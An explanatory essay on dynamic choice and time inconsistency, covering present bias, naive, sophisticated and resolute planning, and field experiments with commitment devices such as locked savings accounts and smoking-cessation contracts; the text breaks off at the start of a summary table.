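# Commitment and the freedom to abandon plans: how settling conflicts between preferences shapes what an agent can do later

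## Why agents make plans and then want to drop them

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with agents who make a series of decisions based on their preferences, where early decisions affect what they can do later. The agent may be a person, a firm or a government. Philosophers, economists and psychologists study the subject because a series of decisions brings a difficulty that a single decision lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes this difficulty as a series of choices that serves the agent's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well.

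Suppose that on Monday Anna, a student with an exam in two weeks, thinks about the coming weekend. On Friday evening she can go out or have an early night, and on Saturday morning she can study or go to the lake. Overnight, the university may announce that it is postponing the exam. A decision tree is a drawing of this situation that starts from a single point on Monday and branches wherever Anna has to choose or an event outside her control could go more than one way. Each route through the tree is one way the weekend could go. A plan specifies a choice for every decision point Anna may reach, such as "have an early night on Friday, then on Saturday study if the exam stands and go to the lake if it is postponed." "Study on Saturday" is not quite a plan because it leaves out Friday's choice.

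The Anna who makes the plan on Monday is the earlier self, and the Anna who has to carry it out on Saturday is the later self. They are the same person, and these terms don't assume any theory of personal identity. The terms are useful because the two selves can disagree, and only the later self can act on Saturday. Economists who model such disagreements mostly treat the person at each moment as a separate agent, who chooses by her current preferences and leaves future behaviour to her future selves, as *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes.

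Suppose Saturday comes and Anna wants to go to the lake. At least three different things could have happened.

### News, a shift in preference, and values never ranked

Anna may have learned something since Monday. If the university has moved the exam, her plan already was to go to the lake. If she wakes with a fever, her plan doesn't cover that, but she would have included it on Monday had she thought of it. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) gives a clear example. Someone offers you one of two lottery tickets and you don't care which. Then you learn that the left one has won, and you now prefer it. You wanted a winning ticket all along, so only your information and the preferences you derive from it have changed.

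An agent that drops a plan because its circumstances changed is still consistent under the usual definition. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) defines consistency by comparing preferences for the same circumstances at different times. What Anna prefers on Monday for Saturday, given some state of affairs, has to match what she prefers on Saturday in that state. If she plans to exercise but twists her ankle and stays home, she has been consistent, because on Monday she would already have preferred to stay home with a twisted ankle. An agent that stuck to its plan regardless would do worse by the standards it had when it made the plan.

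Or Anna may have learned nothing new since Monday. The exam is still on, she is well, the weather is what she expected, and she already knew how pleasant the lake would be. But she ranks the options differently now that the lake is an hour away instead of five days. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which the later self rejects the earlier self's best plan without having learned anything new.

Another possibility is that Anna never ranked the two options. Suppose the trip to the lake is her last chance to see a friend who is moving abroad. On Monday she could not say whether that mattered more or less than the exam, and she did not think the two equally good either. She chose studying because she had to write something down. If she chooses the friend on Saturday, she contradicts no preference she ever held, but by changing course halfway she may end up with something worse than if she had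 promised the friend the day from the start. Preferences with such gaps are called incomplete. Strohmaier and Messerli count forming a ranking where there was none as a change of preference.

Economists have worked out in most detail the case in which an agent's preferences shift although it has learned nothing new. The shift depends on how the agent weighs the near future against the far future.

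### Discounting that never reverses a ranking

Most agents care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. The standard model of this is exponential discounting, which Ericson and Laibson trace to Ramsey in 1928 and Samuelson in 1937. The agent multiplies a benefit t days ahead by δ^t, where δ (the discount factor) is above 0 and at most 1. With δ = 0.9, a benefit loses a tenth of its present value for every extra day of waiting.

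Suppose an agent discounts well-being by a factor of δ per day and can have either 6 units on day 10 or 10 units on day 11. On day 0, these options are worth 6δ^10 and 10δ^11. On day 10, they are worth 6 and 10δ. The day-0 values are the day-10 values multiplied by δ^10, so the agent ranks the options the same way on both days. In general, the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, which stays the same as the agent moves towards them.

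Impatience and inconsistency are separate traits. An agent that discounts exponentially can be impatient to any degree and still be consistent. With δ = 0.5, for example, it takes the 6, since 10δ is only 5, but it would also have chosen the 6 on day 0, so it never has a reason to break a plan.

### Present bias

People seem to have what O'Donoghue and Rabin call present bias. When they compare two future moments, they give the earlier one more relative weight as it gets closer. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would pick the seven hours, but that on the morning of April 1 most of us are apt to put the work off. Their evidence for this case is casual observation, but the pattern is familiar.

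The usual model adds a single number to the exponential formula. If u_t is the agent's well-being in period t, then the agent in period t values the whole stream at

U_t = u_t + βδu_{t+1} + βδ²u_{t+2} + βδ³u_{t+3} + …

The δ has the same meaning as before. The β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything in the future by the same proportion. When β = 1, the formula is the same as exponential discounting. Phelps and Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own interests against those of later ones, and Laibson and others applied it in the 1990s to the successive selves of one person.

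Now take the same two options with β = ½ and δ = 1, so the agent has no long-run impatience.

| Seen from | 6 on day 10 | 10 on day 11 | The agent prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | ½ × 6 = 3 | ½ × 10 = 5 | the 10 |
| Day 10 | 6 | ½ × 10 = 5 | the 6 |

On day 0 both benefits lie in the future, so β halves both and the agent prefers the larger one. On day 10 the 6 is available immediately and is no longer halved, while the 10 still is, so the agent now prefers the 6. The agent has learned nothing new in the meantime, since it knew on day 0 what both options were and when they would arrive.

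In this example, the agent's preference switches only on day 10. On day 9 the values are still 3 and 5, so the ten selves from day 0 to day 9 all prefer to wait, but the day-10 self makes the decision. With smoother discount curves, the switch comes somewhat earlier. If the agent divides each benefit by one plus the number of days until it arrives, the 6 overtakes the 10 half a day before day 10. Present bias does not always produce a reversal. With δ = 1, the day-10 self compares 6 with 10β, so it abandons the plan only if β is below 0.6. An agent with β = 0.8 has the bias and still waits for the 10, though it would reverse its plan for some other pairs of options.

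The numbers represent well-being, not money. Someone who can borrow freely can spend tomorrow's payment today, so her choices between sums of money paid at different times reflect the interest rate as much as her attitude to time.

### Which discounting keeps plans consistent

Before the β-δ formula existed, the economist Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will follow it if everything turns out as expected. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, he imagined a person who has a fixed stock of consumption to spread over a period and chooses the plan that looks best at the outset.

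Strotz let the weight on each date depend on its distance from the present, so a date d days away has weight λ(d). The best plan spreads the stock so that the value of the last unit consumed, times its weight, is the same at every date. If it were higher on Tuesday than on Thursday, the person could gain by moving some consumption from Thursday to Tuesday. Some days later, he solves the problem again for the remaining stock. His tastes at each date haven't changed, but every remaining date is closer, and he now weights it by its new distance. The new solution matches the old one only if the relative weight of any two remaining dates stays the same. For that to hold whenever he reconsiders, the weight must fall by a constant proportion per unit of time, so that λ(d) = k^d for some constant k. Exponential discounting is therefore both necessary and sufficient for consistency. Strotz explains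 that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. The 6-or-10 example violates this condition because day 10 and day 11 count equally when seen from day 0, but day 10 counts double when seen from day 10.

The result concerns weights that depend on how far in the future something is. Weights tied to a calendar date don't make an agent want to drop its plans. Strotz might value champagne on September 26 more than champagne on other days because it is his birthday, and that extra weight doesn't change as the date approaches.

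He saw nothing patently irrational in a person whose preferences conflict over time, provided the person takes the conflict into account. For someone who cannot bind his later self, he proposed what he called consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan the person will not follow through and choosing the best of the rest. In the example, this rules out "wait for the 10" on day 0, however attractive it looks.

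Strotz's argument also assumes that the agent applies the same weighting rule every time it reconsiders. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguishes three properties that earlier work tended to conflate. Preferences are stationary if delaying both options by the same amount never changes how the agent ranks them on a given day. They are time invariant if the agent ranks options by the same rule every day, with delays counted from that day. They are time consistent if the agent's ranking of two options with fixed dates stays the same as time passes. Any two of these properties imply the third, but preferences can have one without the others.

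In Halevy's main experiment, university students chose between $100 immediately and a slightly different sum a week later, and also between the same two payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again. Of 117 students, 56 gave exactly the same answer as before, and a more lenient reading of the data puts the consistent share near 60%. Of the 61 who changed, 37 moved towards the immediate payment, as present bias predicts, and the rest moved the other way. On the first day, 25 of the 61 had shown no sign of a reversal, so a one-off questionnaire would have classified them as consistent. Some people do have present bias, but it is a poor explanation of why people in general revise their choices.

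Some apparent reversals also involve no change of mind. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Schwarz describes someone who likes wine now and then but not two days in a row. She wants wine today because she had none yesterday, and she doesn't want wine in ten days because she knows she will have had some the day before. She prefers wine on one date and no wine on the other, but her present and future selves agree about both dates.

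### Telling news from a change of heart

New information and a shift in preference are easy to separate in theory but harder in practice, because much of what an agent learns between planning and acting is about itself, such as how tired, hungry or short of cash it is. About half of the students in Halevy's experiment who moved towards immediate payment had at some point taken the immediate $100 at every rate on offer, which seems at least as consistent with being short of cash as with a bias.

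The standard argument for a bias is that people revise their plans in one direction. According to the Columbia University lecture slides *Time Preferences*, changes of taste should go in random directions, but in many experiments they do not. When thirsty subjects could have juice now or twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the juice now. When both options were delayed by another twenty minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. Similarly, in a 1998 study of snacks by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they could choose again on the day.

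Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, showed that this argument is weaker than it looks. They built a population of consistent people who reproduce the snack result. On the day, each person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit and a 20% chance of being so overfed that they prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should order the healthy snack, because the expected gain from the unhealthy one, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, is below zero. In this population, 38% of people are in that position and the other 62% already know how they will feel. A week ahead, all of the 38% and a fifth of the 62% order the healthy snack, about 50% in total. On the day, only the overfed 20% want it. Everyone who changes their choice switches from healthy to unhealthy, even though nobody's preferences have shifted.

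They also proved a more general result for options that lie along a single scale, where each person, on the day, likes options less the further they are from her favourite. In that case, data on planned and revised choices can rule out consistency only if, for some pair of options, the ranking on the day always reverses the planned one. They knew of no study of this type that found such a pattern. Attempts to measure β have the same problem. For one stylised set of choices about dividing up work, their estimates of β ranged from 0.15 to above 8, depending on what they assumed people had learned and when. A β above 1 would be a bias towards the future. The version that Strack and Taubinsky published in 2026 shows that inconsistency can be identified if the experimenter can price the options in something whose value to the person stays the same between the two choices, such as money far in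 the future.

Anna is in a somewhat better position than an experimenter because she can remember what she expected. She can ask whether she would have written a different plan on Monday if she had known what she knows on Saturday. But she is answering on Saturday, when she wants to go to the lake, and "I'm more tired than I thought I would be" is both new information and a convenient thing to believe. One Saturday is weak evidence, but if she is more tired than she expected every Saturday, her tiredness is no longer new information, and she should suspect that her preferences are why she wants to drop the plan.

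The conflict is hard to settle in advance because whatever stops Anna from giving in to the lake on Saturday may also stop her from responding to a fever. Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

Anna could do whatever she prefers when Saturday comes, or plan only what she expects to go through with. She could use a commitment device, such as handing a friend money that she gets back only if she studies. She could rely on resolve, or leave the question open until she has to answer it. Each option puts her in a different position, both on Saturday and the next time she makes a plan or asks someone to rely on her. What does each way of settling a conflict allow the agent to do later, and what does the agent have to give up for it?

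## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), a person likes to stream a TV show during her afternoon coffee break. When the break starts, she wants to watch one episode and get back to work. After that episode she wants to watch another, and after the second she wishes she had stopped at one. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent because they change even though she learns nothing new during the first episode.

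### The television tree

In the tree, the viewer first chooses whether to turn the show on. If she does, she chooses after one episode whether to stop. Thoma only ranks the outcomes, and the numbers below fit that ranking. The two columns use separate scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Outcome | Earlier self, before the break | Later self, after one episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
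| No episodes | 6 | 1 |
| One episode | 10 | 6 |
| Two episodes | 2 | 9 |

A naive viewer plans to watch one episode and stop, because that plan looks best before the break. She turns the show on, expecting a value of 10. After the episode she compares the options again, values continuing at 9 and stopping at 6, and watches the second episode. She ends up with the outcome she ranked last when she started.

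A sophisticated viewer starts at the end of the tree. She predicts that after one episode she will prefer 9 to 6 and keep watching, so "watch one and stop" is not a plan she will follow. If she turns the show on, she will watch two episodes, which is worth 2 to her now. Leaving it off is worth 6, so she watches nothing. Reasoning from the last decision back to the first is called backward induction, and it leads to what Strotz called consistent planning.

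A resolute viewer adopts the same plan as the naive one and carries it out. She stops after one episode, even though she would then rather keep watching.

The sophisticated viewer watches no episodes because she can't rely on herself to stop after one, even though both her earlier and later selves prefer one episode to none. Her earlier self prefers it by 10 to 6, and her later self by 6 to 1. They disagree only about whether one episode is better than two. The naive viewer's outcome at least suits her later self. The sophisticated viewer's foresight, without any power to bind herself, only saves her earlier self from her worst outcome.

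### What each viewer can do next

Suppose someone offers the viewer a commitment device before the break. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes such an offer in a decision tree of the same shape. A person wants to spend five minutes on social media but will want thirty once he has logged on. A minute earlier, he can install an app that logs him off after five minutes. Installing it removes his second decision, so he can log on without the risk of staying for thirty minutes. He should install it if five minutes online, minus the cost of the app, is better than staying offline.

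A device that lowers the sophisticated viewer's payoff by c leaves her with 10 − c instead of 6, so she would accept any loss up to 4. Thoma points out that leaving the show off is already a kind of commitment that involves a sacrifice, since the viewer gives up the first episode to keep herself from the second. That sacrifice is 10 − 6 = 4, and she will switch to any device with a smaller loss.

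The naive viewer expects to get 10 without the device and 10 − c with it, so she turns it down at any price. The resolute viewer turns it down for the same reason, but her expectation is correct.

| Viewer | Episodes watched | Value to earlier self | Most she would pay for the device | What a free device would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
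| Resolute | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The naive viewer would gain most from the device but sees no use for it. If she faces the same decision tree tomorrow, she will make the same plan unless she has learned from today. If she has learned, she is in the sophisticated viewer's position and has a reason to buy the device.

Foresight can also be partial. Suppose the viewer thinks she will stop after one episode with probability p. Turning the show on is then worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and she does it if p is above ½. At p = ¾ she expects 8 and would pay at most 2 for the device, so she turns it down at a price of 3 even though she knows she might not stop. If she never stops, she ends up with 2, whereas buying the device would have left her with 7.

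### The definitions

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives exact definitions for agents that discount future rewards. An agent puts weight d(t) on a reward t steps ahead, with d(0) = 1. After n steps, it can value the rest of a plan in two ways. The current value weights rewards from where the agent now stands, so the next reward gets d(0), the one after that d(1), and so on. The original value keeps the weights the agent used at the outset, so the next reward gets d(n), then d(n + 1), and so on.

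- A plan is resolute if, after every possible history, no other plan has a higher original value.
- A plan is naive if every action in it is the first step of some plan with the highest current value at that point.
- A plan is sophisticated if every action in it has the highest current value, given that the agent will follow this same plan from then on.

Naive and resolute agents have the same reasons for their first move, because their current and original values are still the same. They can differ only in later moves.

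The definition of a sophisticated plan refers to the plan itself, which looks circular. Backward induction removes the circularity if the problem is episodic, meaning that it is sure to end within a fixed number of steps. With one step left, the agent takes the action with the best immediate reward. With two steps left, it already knows what it will do at the last step and can value each action accordingly. The same reasoning extends back to the first step. Skalse and Abate use this argument to prove that every episodic problem has a sophisticated plan.

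It may have several, though, and they can differ in value. If the later viewer liked one and two episodes equally, stopping and continuing would both be correct predictions, and foresight alone wouldn't tell the earlier self which to expect. She would get 10 if she expected to stop, and 6 if she expected to continue and left the show off.

The main example is a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step later is 30. The agent divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. At the outset, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and staying home is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The naive agent joins but then goes home, the sophisticated agent doesn't join, and the resolute agent joins and exercises.

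Here the later self would rather be at home than exercising, so the sophisticated agent's outcome is not one that both selves reject. In the television case, the later self also wanted the first episode, so both selves lost something through foresight.

### When the definitions coincide

If an agent discounts exponentially, the naive, sophisticated and resolute plans are all the same as the ordinary optimal plans. Skalse and Abate's proof uses the fact that exponential discounting never reverses a ranking. The plan that was best at the outset stays best, so an agent that keeps to it does the same as one that reconsiders at every step.

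The argument for the sophisticated agent needs one more step, because this agent chooses only its present action and takes its later ones as given. A plan can still be bad overall even if changing any single action wouldn't improve it, as leaving the television off is for the earlier self. Exponential discounting rules this out. Skalse and Abate use the standard result that, under such discounting, policy iteration, which keeps replacing actions with better ones while holding the rest of the plan fixed, stops only at an optimal plan.

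Unlike naive and sophisticated agents, a resolute agent without exponential discounting needs to remember when it made its plan. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later, and it discounts as in the gym example. If it starts at this choice, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it made its plan two steps earlier, it valued the rewards at 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits for the 3. Skalse and Abate use this case to prove that some episodic problems have no stationary resolute plan, meaning one that depends only on the agent's current situation and not on how it got there. Stationary naive and sophisticated plans exist in every episodic problem.

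Two resolute agents with the same tastes and options can choose differently because they made their plans at different times. Theorists disagree about whether the later self has any reason to follow the earlier plan.

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Foresight is not always a safe second best, although the television case might suggest that it is. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that, for activities a person has to do exactly once, its effect depends on whether the pleasant or the unpleasant part comes first. Foresight reduces procrastination on unpleasant tasks, but it makes people even more likely to take a reward too soon.

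For example, an agent with β = ½ and δ = 1 has a restaurant voucher worth 4 on day 1, 7 on day 2 and 12 on day 3. It must also finish a chore by day 3, and the chore has a disutility of 4, 7 or 12 on those same days.

| Agent | Uses the voucher | Does the chore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No present bias | Day 3, worth 12 | Day 1, cost 4 |
| Naive | Day 2, worth 7 | Day 3, cost 12 |
| Sophisticated | Day 1, worth 4 | Day 1, cost 4 |
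| Resolute, planning on day 1 | Day 3, worth 12 | Day 2, cost 7 |

On day 1 the naive agent compares 4 now with half of 12, and keeps the voucher. On day 2 it compares 7 with 6 and uses it. The sophisticated agent foresees that if it waits, it will use the voucher on day 2 and not day 3. Half of 7 is less than 4, so it uses the voucher at once. The same kind of prediction helps with the chore. The naive agent puts the chore off on day 1 because it expects to do it on day 2, when the burden looks like 3.5. The sophisticated agent knows that it would put the chore off again on day 2 and face a burden of 12 on day 3. Half of 12 is more than 4, so it does the chore on day 1.

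The resolute agent does well with the voucher but loses 7 on the chore, because it is already biased on day 1 and plans to do the chore on day 2. Resolve protects a plan from later biases but also preserves any bias already in it. If the agent had planned a day earlier, it would have done the chore on day 1.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also found that a small bias can do severe harm, but only to naive people when the burden is immediate and only to sophisticated people when the reward is. Suppose β is 0.9 and both the voucher's value and the effort the chore takes grow by 10% a day for 30 days. On every day before the last, the sophisticated agent expects to use the voucher tomorrow if it still has it, and tomorrow's dinner is worth only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's. It therefore uses the voucher on day 1 and gets about a sixteenth of the final value. The naive agent keeps comparing today's dinner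 with the one on day 30, and uses the voucher on day 29. With the chore, the naive agent always sees doing it tomorrow as 1% less effort than doing it today, so it waits until the deadline, when the chore takes almost 16 times the original effort. The sophisticated agent does it on day 2.

### Who saves more

Foresight has a hard-to-predict effect on saving for the future, the case economists care about most. A sophisticated saver knows that her later self will spend too much of what she puts aside. This gives her a reason to save less, since some of the money will be wasted from her present point of view, but also a reason to save more, since otherwise too little will be left at the end.

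Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, worked out which reason is stronger. Their agent has a fixed stock of wealth to spread over a lifetime, and its well-being from consuming c in a period is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or log c when θ = 1. The higher θ is, the more the agent dislikes uneven consumption. The sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1, and a smaller share if θ is below 1. At θ = 1 the shares are equal, as Pollak proved in 1968. These results hold for any discount function that produces inconsistency, even one biased towards the future.

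For an agent with three periods to live, β = ½ and δ = 1, their formulas give these savings in the first period:

| θ | Naive agent saves | Sophisticated agent saves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 58.9% |

An agent without present bias would save two-thirds in every row, so foresight falls far short of offsetting the bias. A resolute agent would save as much as the naive one in the first period, but in the second it would keep to the even split that both had planned.

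Warning people about their own present bias therefore may or may not help, depending on θ, and economists disagree about its size. Groneck and colleagues report estimates from about 0.5, common in finance, to 2, common in macroeconomics. With θ = 2 in a lifetime model, the sophisticated agent consumes 0.8% less than the naive one at the start and 1.4% more at the end. The result still holds if investment returns are risky. It fails if labour income is uncertain or the agent can't borrow freely, because the share an agent consumes then depends on its wealth, and a sophisticated agent can influence its later self by leaving it richer or poorer.

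### Telling the types apart

A person's choices in the television tree don't reveal her type. Someone who watches two episodes may have wanted two all along. Someone who watches one may have preferences that never shift, and someone who watches none may not like the show much. Even if an observer knows her preferences at both points, he can't see what she was planning when she turned the show on.

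We could partly tell which kind of viewer she is by asking, before the break, how much she would pay to have the show available. The naive and resolute viewers both expect to watch one episode, so they would pay up to 4. The sophisticated viewer expects to leave the show off, so she would pay nothing. Whether she stops after the first episode would then distinguish the resolute viewer from the naive one.

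Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, based an experiment on this idea. Fifty students at the University of York chose between gambles, and the inconsistency came from how people treat risk rather than from temptation. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, this can't change which option is better.

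In one of the trees, this pattern created a conflict. A student could take a safe branch that paid £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise, or a risky branch that paid nothing with a 75% chance and otherwise let her choose between £30 and an 80% chance of £50. Suppose she likes the overall 20% chance of £50 best at the outset, but prefers the certain £30 if she gets to choose. If she is naive, she takes the risky branch hoping for the £50, then chooses the £30 if she gets that far. The safe branch would have paid her £1 more whether she was lucky or not. A sophisticated student takes the safe branch, and a resolute one takes the risky branch and then gambles on the £50.

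Each student made choices in twelve trees and also bid for each tree in an auction with four other students. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, so each student did best to bid what the tree was worth to them. Hey and Lotito did not ask students for their plans, because students would have had no reason to answer honestly, and forcing them to carry out their answers would have turned the problem into one of commitment. They also secretly fixed the chance moves so that they could observe the later choices.

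They then fitted naive, resolute and sophisticated models to each student's 24 responses and classified the student by the model that fitted best. This gave 25 naive students, 20 resolute and 5 sophisticated. The classification only makes sense for people who violate expected utility theory, and 28 students clearly did. Of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. Economists mostly assume sophistication when they model inconsistent people, and these results count against that assumption.

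Often, no single type fits a person's choices clearly better than the others. Under one version of the model, one student had a 63% probability of being naive, 31% of being sophisticated and 6% of being resolute. Choices of this kind are also noisy. In earlier experiments, people asked the same question twice changed their answer about 25–35% of the time.

A second experiment gave a very different split. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, had 71 people in Rome divide €40 between two options with known odds. Chance picked one of the options, and they then divided whatever they had put on it between two more. Each person did this 27 times. The best-fitting type was resolute for 39 people, sophisticated for 16, naive for 9 and myopic (treating the first decision as if it were the last) for 7. For 35 of the 71, no type fitted significantly better than all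 the others at the 5% level.

The method seems to work reasonably well. When Hey and Panaccione simulated people of known type, with preferences moderately far from expected utility, they identified every naive and resolute one and 97% of the sophisticated ones. They misclassified 30% of the myopic ones, mostly as naive or resolute. These errors can't explain why the naive share fell from half to about an eighth between the two experiments. The tasks differed, and Hey and Lotito suspected that the 15 minutes their students had to study each set of trees encouraged them to make a plan and keep to it. The shares seem to reflect how people handle a particular task more than how they choose in general. Neither experiment involved anything like a craving, and it may be much easier to keep to a plan about gambles than to turn off a show.

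Skalse and Abate studied inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour. They proved that in nearly every environment, several sets of preferences remain possible even if the observer has unlimited observations and knows whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Unless the agent's discounting between the first two steps is exponential at a given rate, some of these sets have different implications for what the agent should do if it discounted exponentially at that rate. An observer who wants to help a present-biased person do what she would choose without the bias therefore can't learn what that is from her behaviour alone.

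People may not belong to fixed types. Benhabib and Bisin (2005), in *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control*, objected that the usual models of sophisticated agents leave out any internal ability to commit. In their model, a person can override an impulse by keeping her attention on her goal. This takes effort, measured by b, and she makes the effort when giving in would leave her more than b worse off by the standards of that goal. A second episode leaves her 10 − 2 = 8 worse off by the earlier viewer's standards. If b is 3, she stops after one, like the resolute viewer. If she is tired or distracted and b is 9, she keeps watching. If she can predict this before the break, she has the sophisticated viewer's reasons to leave the show off, or to pay for something that will stop her.

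## Binding oneself by outside means

A person who doubts that she will keep to a plan can change the situation she will face later. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens even though their song lured sailors to shipwreck. He told his crew to block their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to change course. Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding around the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses could also have stayed safe by blocking his own ears, much as the sophisticated viewer leaves the television off. The ropes let him hear the song and survive, which he could not have done with his hands free.

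The economist Thomas Schelling studied everyday ways people bind themselves. He treated self-control as a contest between two selves, in which the one in charge now can restrict the one in charge later.

### How a device works

The simplest devices remove an option. A smoker destroys her cigarettes, or a shopper leaves her credit cards at home. Neither needs to predict how strong the temptation will be, as long as there is no easy way around the obstacle. But the shopper also can't use her cards to pay for a taxi in an emergency.

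Other devices attach a penalty to an option, as when Anna leaves money with a friend until she has studied. The penalty has to be large enough to change the later self's choice. After one episode, the television viewer values a second one 3 units more than stopping, so if the fine were worth 2 units to her, she would still watch it and pay. The penalty can also be embarrassment in front of friends, or the sickness that the drug Antabuse causes in people who drink. An agent facing a penalty can still break the plan if something important enough comes up.

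A delay can prevent a reversal without any penalty. Suppose the earlier agent with β = ½, which can have 6 on day 10 or 10 on day 11, has to request the 6 a day in advance. On day 9 both rewards are still in the future, so it values them at 3 and 5 and makes no request. On day 10 it prefers the 6, but it is too late to ask. The agent can still get the 6 if it learns by day 9 of a good reason to take it.

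An agent can also hand the choice to someone else. Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation*, recounts that Victor Hugo wrote naked and told his valet to keep his clothes out of reach, so that he could not go out. Immanuel Kant had his servant wake him at five every morning and refuse to let him sleep on, however much he pleaded. Unlike a rope, a helper can use judgement, but the later self can also try to persuade the helper to give in. Ulysses prevented this by having his crew block their ears, so they could not have heard a sensible warning from him either.

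### What happened when people could buy one

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), worked with a bank in the Philippines to design a savings account. Clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so it had no financial advantage. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but asked for documents. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

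Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. A year later, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer, including people who declined, than in the control group. The difference was about 81% of what clients had held at the start.

Most of this gain came from a minority of clients. Half of the accounts received no deposits after the opening 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 clients who chose a target amount reached it within the year. Some of the gain may also have come from the marketing. Another group of clients received a visit encouraging them to save but no offer of the account, and average savings in the offer group did not grow significantly more than in this group. But the offer did make people about 6 percentage points more likely than the visit alone to increase their savings, which is better evidence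 that the account itself helped some of them.

People may lock money away for reasons other than self-control. Ashraf and colleagues found that women whose survey answers showed present bias were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, but found no clear effect for men. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account. They may have been protecting the money from their husbands as much as from their later selves.

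Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a way to help smokers in the Philippines quit. Smokers put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. A bank employee visited most clients every week to collect a deposit. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) signed up. The average client staked about 550 pesos, roughly the cost of six months of cigarettes.

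The most useful result came from a surprise test after twelve months, when no money was at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom roughly 9–15% passed. The range depends mainly on how Giné and colleagues counted people who did not take the test.

This effect seems too large to have come only from the people who signed up. They made up 11% of the group, so their pass rate would have had to rise by at least 30 percentage points. In the largest wave of the trial, at most 24% of them passed at twelve months, even including those who would have quit anyway. The offer may have encouraged some people who turned it down, a possibility Giné and colleagues raise, or the estimate may be too high by chance. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, it is also unclear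 how much the money mattered and how much the weekly visits did.

About two-thirds of the smokers who signed up for the contract failed the six-month test. The contract attracted optimists, since 74% of those who signed up had said before the trial that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. But the smokers who failed had mostly stopped making deposits early, and they lost 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had staked about 1,080. Because each deposit was voluntary, a smoker who was struggling could keep the penalty for failing small.

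### Savers who paid for nothing

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied a device that did require regular deposits. She worked with 913 people in low- and middle-income areas of the Philippines who were each planning a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. She offered everyone a free ordinary account and help with a savings plan. A random half could also commit to the plan's weekly or fortnightly deposits and choose a penalty for defaulting, which would go to charity. A quarter could instead restrict withdrawals, as in the account that Ashraf and colleagues designed.

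By their goal date, on average 130 days later, people in the control group had saved 27 pesos at the bank. The offer of the instalment account raised average savings by 429 pesos after penalties, while the offer to restrict withdrawals raised them by 148. But 55% of those who took the instalment account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after opening the account, so most defaulters saved little or nothing extra. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues found a similar result in a trial of HIV testing in Malawi, published in 2025, where a substantial share of people who chose to risk a deposit lost it.

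Some commitment devices fail less often. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues at a data-entry firm in India, where workers could set themselves a target and receive half pay if they missed it. Setting a target could not raise their pay, but workers set one on 36% of the days they came to work. Having the option raised average output by about 2%. John reports that workers met 97% of these targets, and notes that the stakes were large and the targets cautious.

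| Device | Take-up | Follow-through | Cost of failing |
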